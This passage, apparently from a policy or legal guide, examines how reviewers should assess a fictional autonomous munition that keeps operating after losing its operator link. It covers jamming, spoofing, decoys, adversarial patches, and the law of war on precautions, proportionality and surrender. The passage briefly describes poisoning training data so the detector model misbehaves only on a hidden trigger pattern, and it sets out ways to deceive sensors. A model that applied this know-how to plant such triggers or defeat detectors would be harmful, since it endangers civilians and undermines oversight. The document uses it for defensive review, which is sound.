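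Weapons bought through the Pentagon's faster procurement route get even less attention. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on this route were on the office's list in February 2026. A cheap munition with a new detector could easily be among the other 95 or so. Its manufacturer and the service buying it would still test it, but both want the programme to succeed.

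Outsiders can also see less of the test results. The test office used to publish unclassified annual reports on major weapons, but Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that it had removed them all from its website. POGO, a watchdog group, keeps copies. The separate Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled just three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

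None of this shows that any particular weapon is unsafe, but it means a legal reviewer can no longer assume that the independent office has examined a test report. The reviewer should ask who designed the tests, who held the hidden data and whether anyone outside the programme has checked the results.

### Compare the weapon with people fairly

Human operators choose wrong targets too, so a weapon that sometimes errs might still be an improvement. The analysis of civilian casualties in Afghanistan can't show whether it would be, because it gives only the share of those casualties that misidentification caused. Comparing that share with a false-alarm rate of 1% would require knowing how many vehicles and people the operators looked at.

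The Department of Defense guidebook recommends human performance as a baseline but notes that suitable standards for people may not exist or may not fit the machine's task, and that experts may disagree about how to score performance. In September 2025 the department was still developing tools for comparing machines with people.

A fair test would give people and the munition the same scenes, with the same few targets among many civilian vehicles. It would let the people do what they do in service, such as ask for another look or refuse to decide. Testers would also have to compare false alarms at the same detection rate, because either the people or the munition could keep false alarms low by classifying almost nothing as a target. To have a good chance of telling a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 2%, testers need to show about 2,300 civilian vehicles to the people and as many to the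 munition.

It also matters which people the munition is compared with. Once the link has failed, no operator is available, so making fewer wrong choices than an operator with clear video doesn't settle whether the munition should continue. The commander's other options are to have the munition hold fire, to wait for contact to return, or to send a crewed aircraft, and each has its own risks for civilians and the commander's own troops.

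Even a fair average can hide conditions in which the munition does worse than people. Overall, the munition might wrongly accept 1% of civilian vehicles as targets, while people accept 2%. In snow, it might accept 10%, while people accept 3%. A commander who has both sets of figures can use the munition in summer and leave the winter missions to people.

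## Allow for an enemy who can cut the link and deceive the sensors

Testers estimate how often the fictional munition would choose wrongly by giving it missions like those they expect. An enemy who knows the munition is coming can make the real mission different from the tests, and an enemy with a jammer also decides when and where the munition has to act alone.

### The enemy decides when the weapon acts alone

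In Ukraine links fail all the time, so a lost-link behaviour is more than a backup for rare faults. Each side jams the other's drones so heavily that some now trail a fibre-optic cable to their operator, and an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes treetops littered with it. Jamming is also cheap. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, a gadget that disrupts satellite navigation costs a few dozen dollars.

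Suppose a munition makes a wrong attack on 1% of missions with a link and 10% without one. If the link fails by chance on one mission in 50, the overall rate of wrong attacks is about 1.2%. If an enemy jams nine missions in ten, the rate rises to 9.1%, although the munition is the same. A reviewer should therefore ask for the lost-link behaviour to pass the same tests as the weapon's main mode.

An enemy will usually jam around whatever needs protecting, so the link is most likely to fail as the munition nears possible targets, which is also when an operator is most useful. In a study of operational risk for CNAS, Scharre describes an episode from the 1999 Kosovo war in which an American crew was steering a weapon by its camera towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds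 left, the crew steered the weapon into an empty field. If a jammer had cut the link in those last seconds, it would have removed the only check on the strike.

Jamming the link protects the radar if the weapon then disarms or waits. If the weapon keeps attacking, jamming does not protect the radar by itself, but it does remove the person who might have recognised a decoy. An enemy with good decoys therefore has a reason to jam the link and make the weapon act on its own.

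RNT Foundation's *More GNSS Jamming = More AI controlled weapons faster* (2026) argues that successful jamming is speeding development of weapons with no human in the loop. Jamming does push developers in that direction, but most Ukrainian drones with a target lock still attack only what an operator has marked. Armed forces can therefore respond to jamming without letting the machine choose the target.

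### A boundary is only as good as the munition's position

To follow the rule "attack only inside the square", the munition compares its calculated position with a stored boundary. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver can at least report that it has no position. Spoofing sends false signals, from which the receiver calculates a wrong position, perhaps without any warning. Suppose the munition is 3 km outside the square, but its receiver puts it 2 km inside with a margin of error of ten metres. Telling the munition to hold fire near the boundary doesn't help, because the margin of error is false too.

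Ukrainian drones repeatedly strayed into Finland and the Baltic states in 2026. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reported on a strike in Latvia and quoted a Ukrainian official who said Russia was spoofing the drones and diverting them. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported that NATO scrambled jets in November after at least four more drones strayed. Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia, and drones can also stray because of jamming or a fault. In any of these cases, a drone with a boundary stored on board would have checked it against the same wrong position.

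Engineers can check the satellite-derived position against other sources. Motion sensors need no outside signal, but their errors add up. If they drift by 2 km an hour, the munition could be 1.8 km off after 55 minutes without satellites. A rule that allows for this error would let it attack in only about 40 of the square's 100 square kilometres. A camera can match the ground against stored maps, but fresh snow or featureless fields may leave it little to match.

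The reviewer should ask for trials in which testers fed the munition a false position. The results should show how far the munition crossed the boundary before its software detected the problem, and what the munition did next. A list of navigation sensors is not enough, because the software may simply use the satellite position whenever it has one.

### The clock and the stored files

Many systems also take the time from navigation satellites. If false signals set the munition's clock back, its 60 minutes of permission could last until it runs out of fuel. A timer that counts from launch avoids this because it doesn't need the satellite signal, and even an ordinary quartz timer gains or loses well under a second in an hour. The reviewer should ask which clock controls the expiry, what happened when testers supplied a false time, and whether the count resets if the computer restarts in flight.

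Before launch, someone at a supplier or maintenance depot could change a boundary or threshold in the munition's stored rules, or change the model itself. Engineers guard against this with a digital signature, a code they compute from the approved file using a secret key. The munition checks the signature before flight and does not arm if the file has changed.

A valid signature shows that a file is the approved version, but that version may itself be unsound. If an enemy has slipped altered pictures into the training data, the finished model may behave normally except when it encounters a particular pattern, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include. The reviewer should ask where the training data came from, who can sign a new version, and what record shows that the files on each munition match those the testers examined.

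### Orders that arrive late

Suppose the link returns at minute 30 and the munition receives an abort order. The commander may have sent it, or an enemy may have faked it to save the radar. An enemy could also record a genuine signal from the operator's station and resend it, so that the condition "not withdrawn" would appear to be met when nobody is in contact. This deception is more dangerous because it could let an attack go ahead after a ceasefire, whereas a false abort order wastes a mission. Engineers can protect both kinds of message with a code that only the commander's equipment can produce and that the munition accepts only once.

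People also fall for false messages. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench when it was unclear which side held it. Within two minutes, a drone's camera showed two soldiers coming out to check the trench, which showed that the Russians had been listening and already held it. But people can reject a message that makes no sense. Scharre observes that a soldier who hears an order to attack friendly forces may dismiss it as a ruse, whereas an autonomous weapon can't consider the wider context.

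The reviewer should ask how the munition responded to forged, repeated and delayed messages. The test report should also give the share of genuine abort orders that got through under jamming, because strict checks may reject a genuine order that interference has damaged.

### How the weapon regains permission

An enemy who can switch a jammer on and off also influences when the munition's conditions are met again. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, uses the term "permission state" for the actions that software may carry out without fresh human input. Oktenli worries about a weapon that correctly loses permission to attack when its sensors or link degrade, then regains it after a single good reading.

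Oktenli's rule is "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The munition loses permission as soon as its position becomes doubtful, even for a moment. It regains permission only after the readings have stayed good for a set time, a separate sensor has confirmed them, or an operator has given new input. A thermostat similarly switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 to avoid switching constantly around 20.

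If the enemy alternates five seconds of interference with five seconds of quiet, a munition without a recovery rule has permission to attack about half the time, at moments the enemy chooses. With a recovery rule that requires 30 seconds of good readings, it never regains permission. Oktenli also wants permission to lapse if the target track, the position or the model version changes before the attack.

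Oktenli gives no test results for these proposals, but they are easy to test because testers can record the permission state throughout a simulated attack and look for moments when permission returned too early. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual already calls for adversarial inputs and electronic attack, but Oktenli notes that it doesn't make the permission state over time a standard measurement.

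### Decoys and altered appearance

Russia uses inflatable copies of aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems to draw Ukrainian weapons away from real ones. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), some aircraft mock-ups cost only a few hundred dollars, and one Chinese manufacturer advertises models that also imitate the heat and radio emissions of real equipment, though this is only a sales claim. At $500 each, 100 decoys would cost as much as one $50,000 munition.

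Some decoys may already be aimed at machines. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that mannequins in military gear are imitating air-defence crews at roadside positions. Analysts at the Telegram channel that published the footage think the mannequins are probably meant to counter drones that find and attack targets on their own, but nobody has shown that this works. Maurin founded a company that makes decoys and has a commercial interest in them, but also says that their effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known decoy. A munition whose model is fixed at launch can't learn this in flight, so the improvement would have to wait for the next version.

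Decoys can make the munition's detections much less reliable. The commander's square held 5 radar vehicles and 500 civilian ones, and about 49% of detections were correct. If the enemy adds 15 decoys and the detector accepts 80% of them, it makes 12 more false detections, and the share that are correct falls to 22%. A strike on a decoy may only waste a munition, but the enemy could place the decoy beside a farmhouse.

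Researchers have also tested whether printed patterns can hide vehicles from aerial detectors, with mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed cars from a rooftop and a drone. With the patterns in place, the detector's confidence score for the presence of an object fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. The researchers had full access to the detector, YOLOv3, an old design. They compared cars with patterns to cars without them, so some of the drop may have come from covering part of the car or its surroundings. In their computer tests, random patterns also lowered the score by 11% to 35%.

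Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) controlled for this by comparing each pattern with another object of the same size in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. In simulation, the pattern itself made each of the four detectors miss at most an extra 2.6% of vehicles. A physical test found no effect, but it was too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%. The patterns worked better on some models that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. On one of these, the success rate fell from 69% in the lowest simulated flights to 4% in the highest.

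These results don't show that a printed pattern reliably defeats aerial detectors, or that detectors are safe from it. Both studies also concern hidden vehicles, which make the attacker miss a target. False alarms are more dangerous to civilians, and neither study measured them. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image classifiers labelled pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The researchers had generated those pictures on a computer, so the experiment shows that classifiers can be confidently wrong, but not how often this would happen from the air.

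The reviewer should ask for the detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. The reviewer should also ask who tried to deceive the exact version on board, how long they had, and whether they tried to make it identify civilian vehicles as targets.

### One soldier's error and one flaw in a thousand munitions

Scharre measures a weapon's risk partly by its damage potential, meaning the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on its warhead, how many targets it can attack, how far it can travel and how long it operates alone. An American HARM missile, which homes in on a radar the crew has chosen, flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so with the same fault it has far longer to find a wrong target. Each can hit only one target, but a drone with several missiles could keep attacking until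 it ran out.

Scharre adds up the damage potential of every copy of an identical weapon in operation. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of mistaking a certain kind of bus for a target. About ten will make the mistake, and the chance that more than 20 do is below 0.2%. Now suppose 1,000 munitions share one model, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that makes it accept this kind of bus as a target. The average is again ten mistakes, but the actual number will be either none or 1,000. An enemy who discovers the flaw can also make sure the munitions encounter such a bus.

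Soldiers are not fully independent of one another, since they share training and orders. US Army investigators criticised Patriot crews in general for "trusting the system without question". Even so, people can pass on a warning. After a Patriot battery shot down a friendly aircraft for the first time in 2003, the army put its batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. That didn't stop the second accident, but it shows how an army can try to correct a fault while its crews are in contact.

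Nobody can recall or patch munitions flying without a link. If a force launches all 1,000 of its munitions with permission to attack for 60 minutes, and someone discovers a flaw in their software at minute 12, the force must wait 48 minutes for the permission to expire. If it had launched only 20, it could still repair the other 980 on the ground. The reviewer should ask how many munitions with the same software may be in the air at once, and who set that number. Loading different models on different munitions could also help, but models trained on the same pictures often make the same mistakes.

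Such failures can happen without an enemy. Scharre describes how the computers on eight American F-22 fighters all shut down when the jets crossed the International Date Line on their first Pacific deployment. The designers knew that the line existed, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

### An enemy can disable a cautious weapon by creating doubt

If a munition holds fire whenever its readings conflict, an enemy can prevent an attack by causing a conflict. With the 30-second recovery rule, a short burst of interference every 29 seconds could keep the munition from attacking for the whole hour. The munition would also hold fire if its detector mistook a mannequin for a civilian.

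Oktenli considers the objection that such caution lets an enemy create a sanctuary by jamming continuously, and replies that keeping full permission when the evidence is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission". That is a good reason not to ignore the doubt, but the radar still survives and continues to threaten troops or aircraft.

The invented figures below show what might happen to 100 munitions under three settings. Wrong attacks include attacks on decoys, and the remaining munitions hold fire.

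| Setting | Ordinary trials: right / wrong attacks | Enemy deception: right / wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire on any doubt | 60 / 2 | 5 / 1 |
| Hold fire only on doubt about position or people nearby | 75 / 4 | 30 / 6 |
| Attack despite doubt | 90 / 8 | 45 / 50 |

A buyer who looks only at the ordinary trials may well prefer the loosest setting, which performs worst when the sensors are deceived. Testers should therefore report both kinds of attack for every form of deception they try.

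The middle setting gives each condition its own default. A lost link alone doesn't stop the munition, so an enemy can't disable it just by jamming the link. Doubt about people nearby still stops it, because loosening that rule would shift the risk to civilians. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, even if an enemy created the doubt with a mannequin.

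People who are unsure about a target can often resolve the doubt by looking again. Militarnyi reports that Russian decoys force Ukrainian units to verify targets further before using scarce precision weapons. Those units can send another drone or ask another unit, but a munition without a link can only make another pass with the same sensors and less fuel.

Oktenli suggests limiting the enemy's gain by letting a weapon that has lost permission to attack keep doing other work, such as watching, tracking a target or returning to a set area. This suits a reusable drone, which can bring its pictures back. It is much less useful for a single-use munition that can't land, because whatever the munition records is lost unless the link returns before its fuel runs out.

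## Decide which judgements can be made before launch

A munition that has lost its link can take another look at a doubtful target, but no human can reconsider the decision to attack. It relies on front-loaded judgement, which is human judgement made before launch and applied later without further human input. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much of the judgement required by the law of war can be made that early.

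### The case for judging in advance

Deveraux argues that people control an autonomous weapon by designing it, tasking it and choosing when and where to use it, and wants the US military to stop concentrating on what an operator can do after activating it. Deveraux thinks a launch requires no further judgement if a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, as it would for any other destructive munition. Deveraux borrows Robert Work's standard that the weapon's use must be "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack".

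The staff would work through a checklist covering the flight path, the area where the weapon may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. Deveraux also reads American policy as forbidding a weapon to change its mission without new guidance, and as requiring it to destroy itself or return if it can't get any. This reading goes further than the directive's wording, but under either, the weapon can continue its original mission without a link.

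Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, similarly propose that people use mission command to direct highly autonomous machines instead of trying to control every step. In mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army, the commander states the intent, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the rest. But this depends on subordinates who understand what an order is for and notice when it no longer makes sense. The fictional munition is given the constraints but lacks that understanding. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to the question of whether machines can meet some of the principles of mission command.

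In 2018 the United States gave the UN expert group an example, quoted by Deveraux, of a judgement that can be made before launch. An autonomous system could be confined to an enemy headquarters complex, and using it there would be like firing artillery at an area that is itself a military objective. The example is persuasive because everything inside the boundary is part of the target. The fictional commander's square is 100 square kilometres of countryside with 500 civilian vehicles in it, so the commander can judge much less before launch from the boundary alone.

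### Whether the law requires a human to judge

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the law professor Jensen (2020) argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not specify who or what must perform it. Jensen finds that an autonomous weapon could in principle satisfy each clause of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which contains those rules. In each case, a state may field the weapon only if it really can comply. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued similarly in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon by hand.

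Jensen also uses an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot attacks a target that can't be seen in bad weather. The pilot relies on the staff and lawyers who approved the target, on the aircraft's computer and on the bomb's guidance system, and makes no legal assessment. Such attacks are routine. Article 57 applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, so Jensen concludes that responsibility was never confined to the person who releases the weapon.

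The ICRC reads the same rules as requiring people to judge the specific context of each attack. According to AFCEA's *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability*, it does not oppose new weapons technology as such and accepts that greater precision may spare civilians. But Boulanin and colleagues report that it seriously doubts whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law in most circumstances, particularly where conditions change unpredictably or the weapon operates over a large area or for a long time.

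Jensen is right that Article 57 never mentions a human in the loop, but this matters less for the fictional munition because its detector can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage. People have to do that, and without a link they have to do it before launch. Ekelhof's pilot is in a better position than the fictional commander because someone checked the specific target before the aircraft took off.

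It also matters when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when someone activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is then in direct danger. On this view, the attack starts at minute 0, when people are still in charge, but continues for as long as the munition searches for targets. Others think an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If that happens at minute 40, the attack starts when nobody can carry out an attacker's duties.

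### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Under Article 57, attackers must call off an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target or the expected civilian harm makes it unlawful. This requirement is the hardest to meet with judgements made before launch, because it concerns facts that emerge after the original decision.

One reply is that people have always used weapons they couldn't call back. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem to the first rock thrown in anger. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the philosopher Nathan Wood adds that a weapon is not an agent and so can't attack anyone. People attack when they launch it, and the weapon then carries out a process, much as a shell follows its path or a guided missile follows its program.

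Artillery is a weak comparison for the fictional munition. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so little can change on the way. Even the American SADARM shell, which released two charges that searched for vehicles as they came down by parachute, scanned a circle only about 150 metres across. The commander's square covers more than 5,000 times that area.

A cruise missile is a better comparison. At 880 km/h it takes 68 minutes to fly 1,000 km, longer than the munition's whole mission, and armed forces have used such missiles for decades. But people choose where a cruise missile will hit and can study the surroundings beforehand, so a school bus arriving two kilometres away does not affect the strike. With the munition, nobody knows at launch where in the square it will strike. Newer American Tomahawk missiles can receive a new target in flight, which makes it harder to argue that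 calling off an attack was never feasible.

Besides the comparison with projectiles, Jensen also says that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack on the basis of evidence it receives from outside or gathers itself. Losing the link removes the outside evidence. If headquarters learns at minute 12 that medics have set up an aid post beside the radar vehicle, the commander has a duty to stop the attack but no way to do it. The munition may still detect a red cross and hold fire, but only if the medics have displayed one and the camera can resolve it.

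The duty of constant care counts against the possible argument that, if nobody learns about the aid post, nothing has "become apparent" and nobody has broken the rule. Accepting that argument would reward attackers for choosing a weapon that keeps them ignorant. A manual on the law of cyber operations that Jensen helped to write interprets the duty as requiring awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. The manual covers cyber operations, but the treaty uses the same words for every kind of military operation.

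A commander who expects the link to fail knows that it may be impossible to cancel the attack, and has to take this into account when choosing the weapon. Launching it is much easier to defend if the relevant facts are unlikely to change before it strikes.

### Proportionality before anyone has seen the target

The fictional commander has to judge proportionality at minute 0, without knowing which radar vehicle the munition will find, where that vehicle will be or who will be near it.

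Wood describes a case in which judging an attack before launch seems to work. An enemy command centre in a city holds many soldiers and five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood supposes that destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must choose it over the bomb because the law requires attackers to keep civilian harm low.

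Critics could object that the drone aims at the cleaners, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood's answer is that the attacker is directing both weapons at the command centre, a lawful target. This seems to work when people have studied a single building and can predict the drone's mistakes, but it doesn't carry over easily to open country. If the munition hits a farm lorry in an empty field, there is no surrounding command centre that the attacker could have been aiming at. Wood also requires a weapon to be predictable enough for its mission. With a threshold of 0.80, about half of the munition's detections in the square would be civilian vehicles, and it is hard to see how it could meet that requirement.

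The military advantage can change as well. Suppose the commander accepts some risk to two farm workers nearby in order to destroy the radar, because it threatens aircraft that will cross the square at minute 30. By minute 45 the aircraft have left. The farm workers are in as much danger as before, but destroying the radar now achieves less. The munition cannot detect this change and could still attack unless someone gave it an earlier deadline.

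A commander can avoid most of the weighing by setting the acceptable harm at zero, because an attack that nobody expects to harm civilians or their property can't cause excessive harm. The rule that no clinic, ambulance or civilian may be within 200 metres of the target does roughly this. The munition will then not carry out some attacks that a person could lawfully have approved, and it will still make mistakes when the camera misses someone.

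Article 57 adds that if several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one they can attack with the least expected danger to civilians. Jensen accepts that this takes judgement, and would have a weapon's legal review cover its ability to choose correctly. The munition attacks the first vehicle that meets its conditions, even if a second one stands in an empty field a kilometre away. The commander can partly make up for this before launch by having the munition search the emptiest parts of the square first.

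### Surrender and wounds

Nobody can know at launch who will surrender 40 minutes later. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. It also protects people whom an attacker should have recognised as being in this position.

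In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) gives two reasons why surrender is hard for machines to recognise. A camera that can find soldiers may not be able to tell that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands. The signs also differ between countries and types of unit, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention. Some soldiers may only pretend to surrender, so a weapon that spares everyone who raises their hands is easy to exploit. But a weapon that too readily classifies surrender as a trick will kill people who have given up.

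Wood replies that soldiers who want to surrender must legally make it clear, for instance with a white flag or raised hands, so attackers don't have to guess their intentions. Wood believes machines can already recognise such signs reliably. As for the wounded, courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle from the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic after the Second World War. Infantry clearing a trench can see and hear whether an enemy is helpless, but the crew of a fast aircraft can't and isn't legally required to.

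That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a weapon must be able to detect every wounded soldier. It is a weaker excuse for a commander who could have used a weapon that sends back pictures, because the commander's own choice limited what anyone could know.

Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A torpedo is on a tight leash. The person who fires it has seen that the target ship has not surrendered. Some torpedoes can travel for 40 minutes, and if the ship surrendered in that time, Sparrow would call the sinking a tragedy and not a war crime. A weapon on a long leash searches for a long time and may attack something nobody singled out, so no human has checked whether that target has surrendered. The fictional munition is on a long leash, even though its mission lasts only 20 minutes longer than a 40-minute torpedo run.

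When a weapon has wide freedom to act on its own, Sparrow doubts that a low average risk of hitting people who have surrendered is enough. If attackers owe reasonable precautions to the particular person whose life is at stake, a calculation about targets in general may not meet that duty. The ban on ordering that there be no survivors may also apply, depending on whether it requires commanders to protect the chance to surrender or only forbids them from denying it on purpose. Sparrow leaves that question open.

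Most remedies Sparrow considers would help little with a weapon that has no link. It can't ask a human for permission. If it attacks only units that are firing, the enemy can stop firing until the weapon leaves. Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signal surrender, but irregular fighters are unlikely to have them, and the jamming that cut the weapon's link might block the beacon's signal too.

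Sparrow's preferred remedy is to use such weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to see. Tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and climbing out. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag. Infantry in a town or jungle are the hardest case. The crew of a radar vehicle is in between, since they may be in a closed cabin and have no turret to turn.

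There is also no agreed standard for how well a machine would have to perform. Sparrow sets out three possibilities without choosing between them: how well soldiers actually perform, how well they perform when they make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Suppose soldiers overlook 10% of surrenders in practice, and those who make every reasonable effort overlook 3%. A detector that overlooks 5% would meet the first standard but fail the other two.

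### How a judgement ages

Boulanin and colleagues say that an attack's lawfulness depends on the "continuing validity" of the assumptions the weapon's users made at the start. A simple calculation shows how quickly an assumption can become invalid.

Suppose that at minute 0 there are no civilians within 200 metres of a radar vehicle, and that civilians arrive there independently of one another at an average rate of 0.5 an hour. In any one minute, the chance of an arrival is about 0.8%, so the chance that nobody comes is about 99.2%. Multiplying this by itself for every minute that passes gives, to a close approximation:

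chance that nobody has come = e^(−0.5 × hours)

| Age of the judgement | Chance that nobody has come |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% |
| 60 minutes | 61% |
| 2 hours | 37% |

Even if the commander was right at minute 0, the chance of still being right at minute 60 is only 61%. If the rate were one an hour, that chance would be 37%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions that can easily be wrong:

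- **The place was empty at the start.** If the square's 500 civilian vehicles were spread evenly, there would be a 47% chance of finding at least one within 200 metres of any given point.
- **The information was fresh.** If the last reconnaissance picture was 40 minutes old at launch, the judgement is 100 minutes old at minute 60, and the chance is 43%.
- **People arrive independently.** If they come in families of five, the same average means one arrival every ten hours. The chance at minute 60 rises to 90%, but when the judgement fails, five people are in danger.
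- **The rate is constant.** It may jump when a school closes for the day or an explosion brings rescuers, and fall when people flee.
- **Nobody leaves.** If every visitor stays for exactly ten minutes, the chance that the place is empty never falls below 92%.
- **Arrivals are a matter of chance.** The radar crew can drive to a village, or park beside a clinic on purpose.

An on-board camera can partly update the judgement of whether people are present, but not the commander's judgement of the military advantage. At minute 60 there is a 39% chance that someone has come. If a detector that finds 80% of the people present reports nobody, that chance falls to 11%. Under trees, where the detector might find only 20% of people, the chance falls only to 34%.

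### Limits that keep a judgement valid

The most direct remedy is a shorter mission. At 0.5 arrivals an hour, the chance that nobody has arrived stays above 90% for almost 13 minutes. Someone has to decide whether 90% is high enough, because the formula gives only the probability, not the acceptable level of risk.

A smaller area helps because people can look at all of it shortly before launch. Suppose a reconnaissance drone takes a picture every two seconds, each covering 200 metres by 112 metres. Photographing the commander's whole square would take about two and a half hours, so the first pictures would be badly out of date by the time the last ones arrived. Photographing a square one kilometre on a side would take a minute and a half.

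A judgement that a target is military is also more likely to stay valid if the weapon may attack only certain types of target. Boulanin and colleagues note that a warship or an incoming missile is military by nature and will probably remain so while the weapon is operating. A bridge is a military objective only as long as it matters to the fighting, so a judgement about it can go out of date. Deveraux considers allowing autonomous attacks only on targets that are easy to distinguish, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, or ruling out wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Such rules would be difficult to apply to the fictional munition, because its target is an air-defence system but its camera may see little more than the outline of a lorry. Deveraux worries that a short list of permitted targets would make the weapons less useful and prefers to ban specific actions,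 which leaves more for each commander to decide.

The setting probably makes the biggest difference. The arrival rates in this table are invented, and the calculation again assumes that nobody was there at the start.

| Setting | Civilians arriving near the target | Nobody has come after 60 minutes | Chance stays above 90% for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.01 an hour | 99% | More than 10 hours |
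| Empty front line | 0.1 an hour | 90% | About 63 minutes |
| Town | 10 an hour | Practically 0% | 38 seconds |

The US Navy relied on the sea being empty when it fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk in the 1980s. According to Deveraux, a crew fired the missile towards the estimated position of a ship beyond the horizon, and the missile then searched for it by radar. The Navy never used this version against an enemy. A warship at 30 knots can be anywhere in an area of about 2,400 square kilometres after half an hour, and near a busy shipping lane that area would also contain tankers and fishing boats. The figure for the open sea applies only far from such traffic.

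On an empty front line, most civilians have left, so judgements made about them before launch remain fairly reliable. But this is also where soldiers are most likely to be wounded or trying to surrender. Wood notes that both sides in Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and launch assaults, so a van near the front may be a lawful target or an ambulance. A commander who chooses this setting because it has few civilians should probably limit the weapon to attacking equipment with nobody near it.

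In a town, a judgement about who is nearby goes out of date almost at once. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that where civilians are concentrated and circumstances may change quickly, users need more than planning assumptions, such as tighter limits and real-time supervision. If they are right, a weapon that loses its link over a town should stop attacking. Wood would allow more, but concedes that an autonomous weapon with no limits on time and place could pose grave risks to large areas. Both sides therefore accept limits on time and place, but disagree about how much human judgement those limits can replace.

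### Which approvals survive minute 5

Before launching the fictional munition, the commander approves several things at once. The loss of the link affects them differently.

| What people approve or assume at minute 0 | What happens to it after minute 5 |
|---|---|
| This class of radar vehicle is a lawful target | Holds for the hour, unless a particular vehicle is a wreck or its crew has given up |
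| The munition may attack only inside the square and only until minute 60 | Holds, as long as its position and clock are right |
| This munition is the right weapon for the task | Nobody can revise the choice, even if a better option appears |
| No civilians are near the target | Ages from the last time anyone looked; the camera can partly refresh it |
| The expected civilian harm is not excessive | Fails if the harm or the advantage changes, unless a stricter rule replaces the weighing |
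| The commander still wants the attack | Nobody can confirm or withdraw it |

Two judgements are missing from the table because nobody could have made them at minute 0. The first is whether the object the munition finds is a radar vehicle, which depends entirely on the detector. The second is whether the crew is surrendering or wounded, which no person can check. The rule to hold fire when anyone is outside the vehicle covers only some of those cases.

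Approvals of the legal rules, the search area and the time limit are the most likely to remain valid after launch. They could justify letting the munition keep flying and searching, but they are not enough to justify an attack at minute 59, because by then the judgements about civilians and military advantage may be almost an hour old.

The commander can deal with this by setting an earlier deadline for judgements that become less reliable with time. Suppose people have checked the likely hiding places just before the link fails at minute 5, and that 0.5 civilians an hour arrive at each. If the commander wants at least a 90% chance that nobody has arrived at a given place, permission to attack there should end at about minute 17 instead of minute 60. On empty farmland with one arrival every 20 hours, permission could last the whole hour under the same standard. In a village, where people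 arrive more often, it would have to end soon after the link failed.

A vehicle that the operator marked at minute 4 is an easier case. If the munition keeps tracking it and strikes at minute 7, the strike relies on a person's three-minute-old judgement of that specific vehicle and its surroundings. At 0.5 arrivals an hour, there is a 98% chance that nobody has come near it since. A commander who wants to keep some ability to attack after losing the link could therefore allow the munition a few minutes to finish attacking a marked vehicle, but forbid it to choose a new one.

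## Authorise the launch, keep a record and assign responsibility

In the United States, a munition like the fictional one has to pass a legal review and a policy review by senior Pentagon officials before a commander may decide to launch it. The commander can then tighten its limits for one mission.

### What each approval covers

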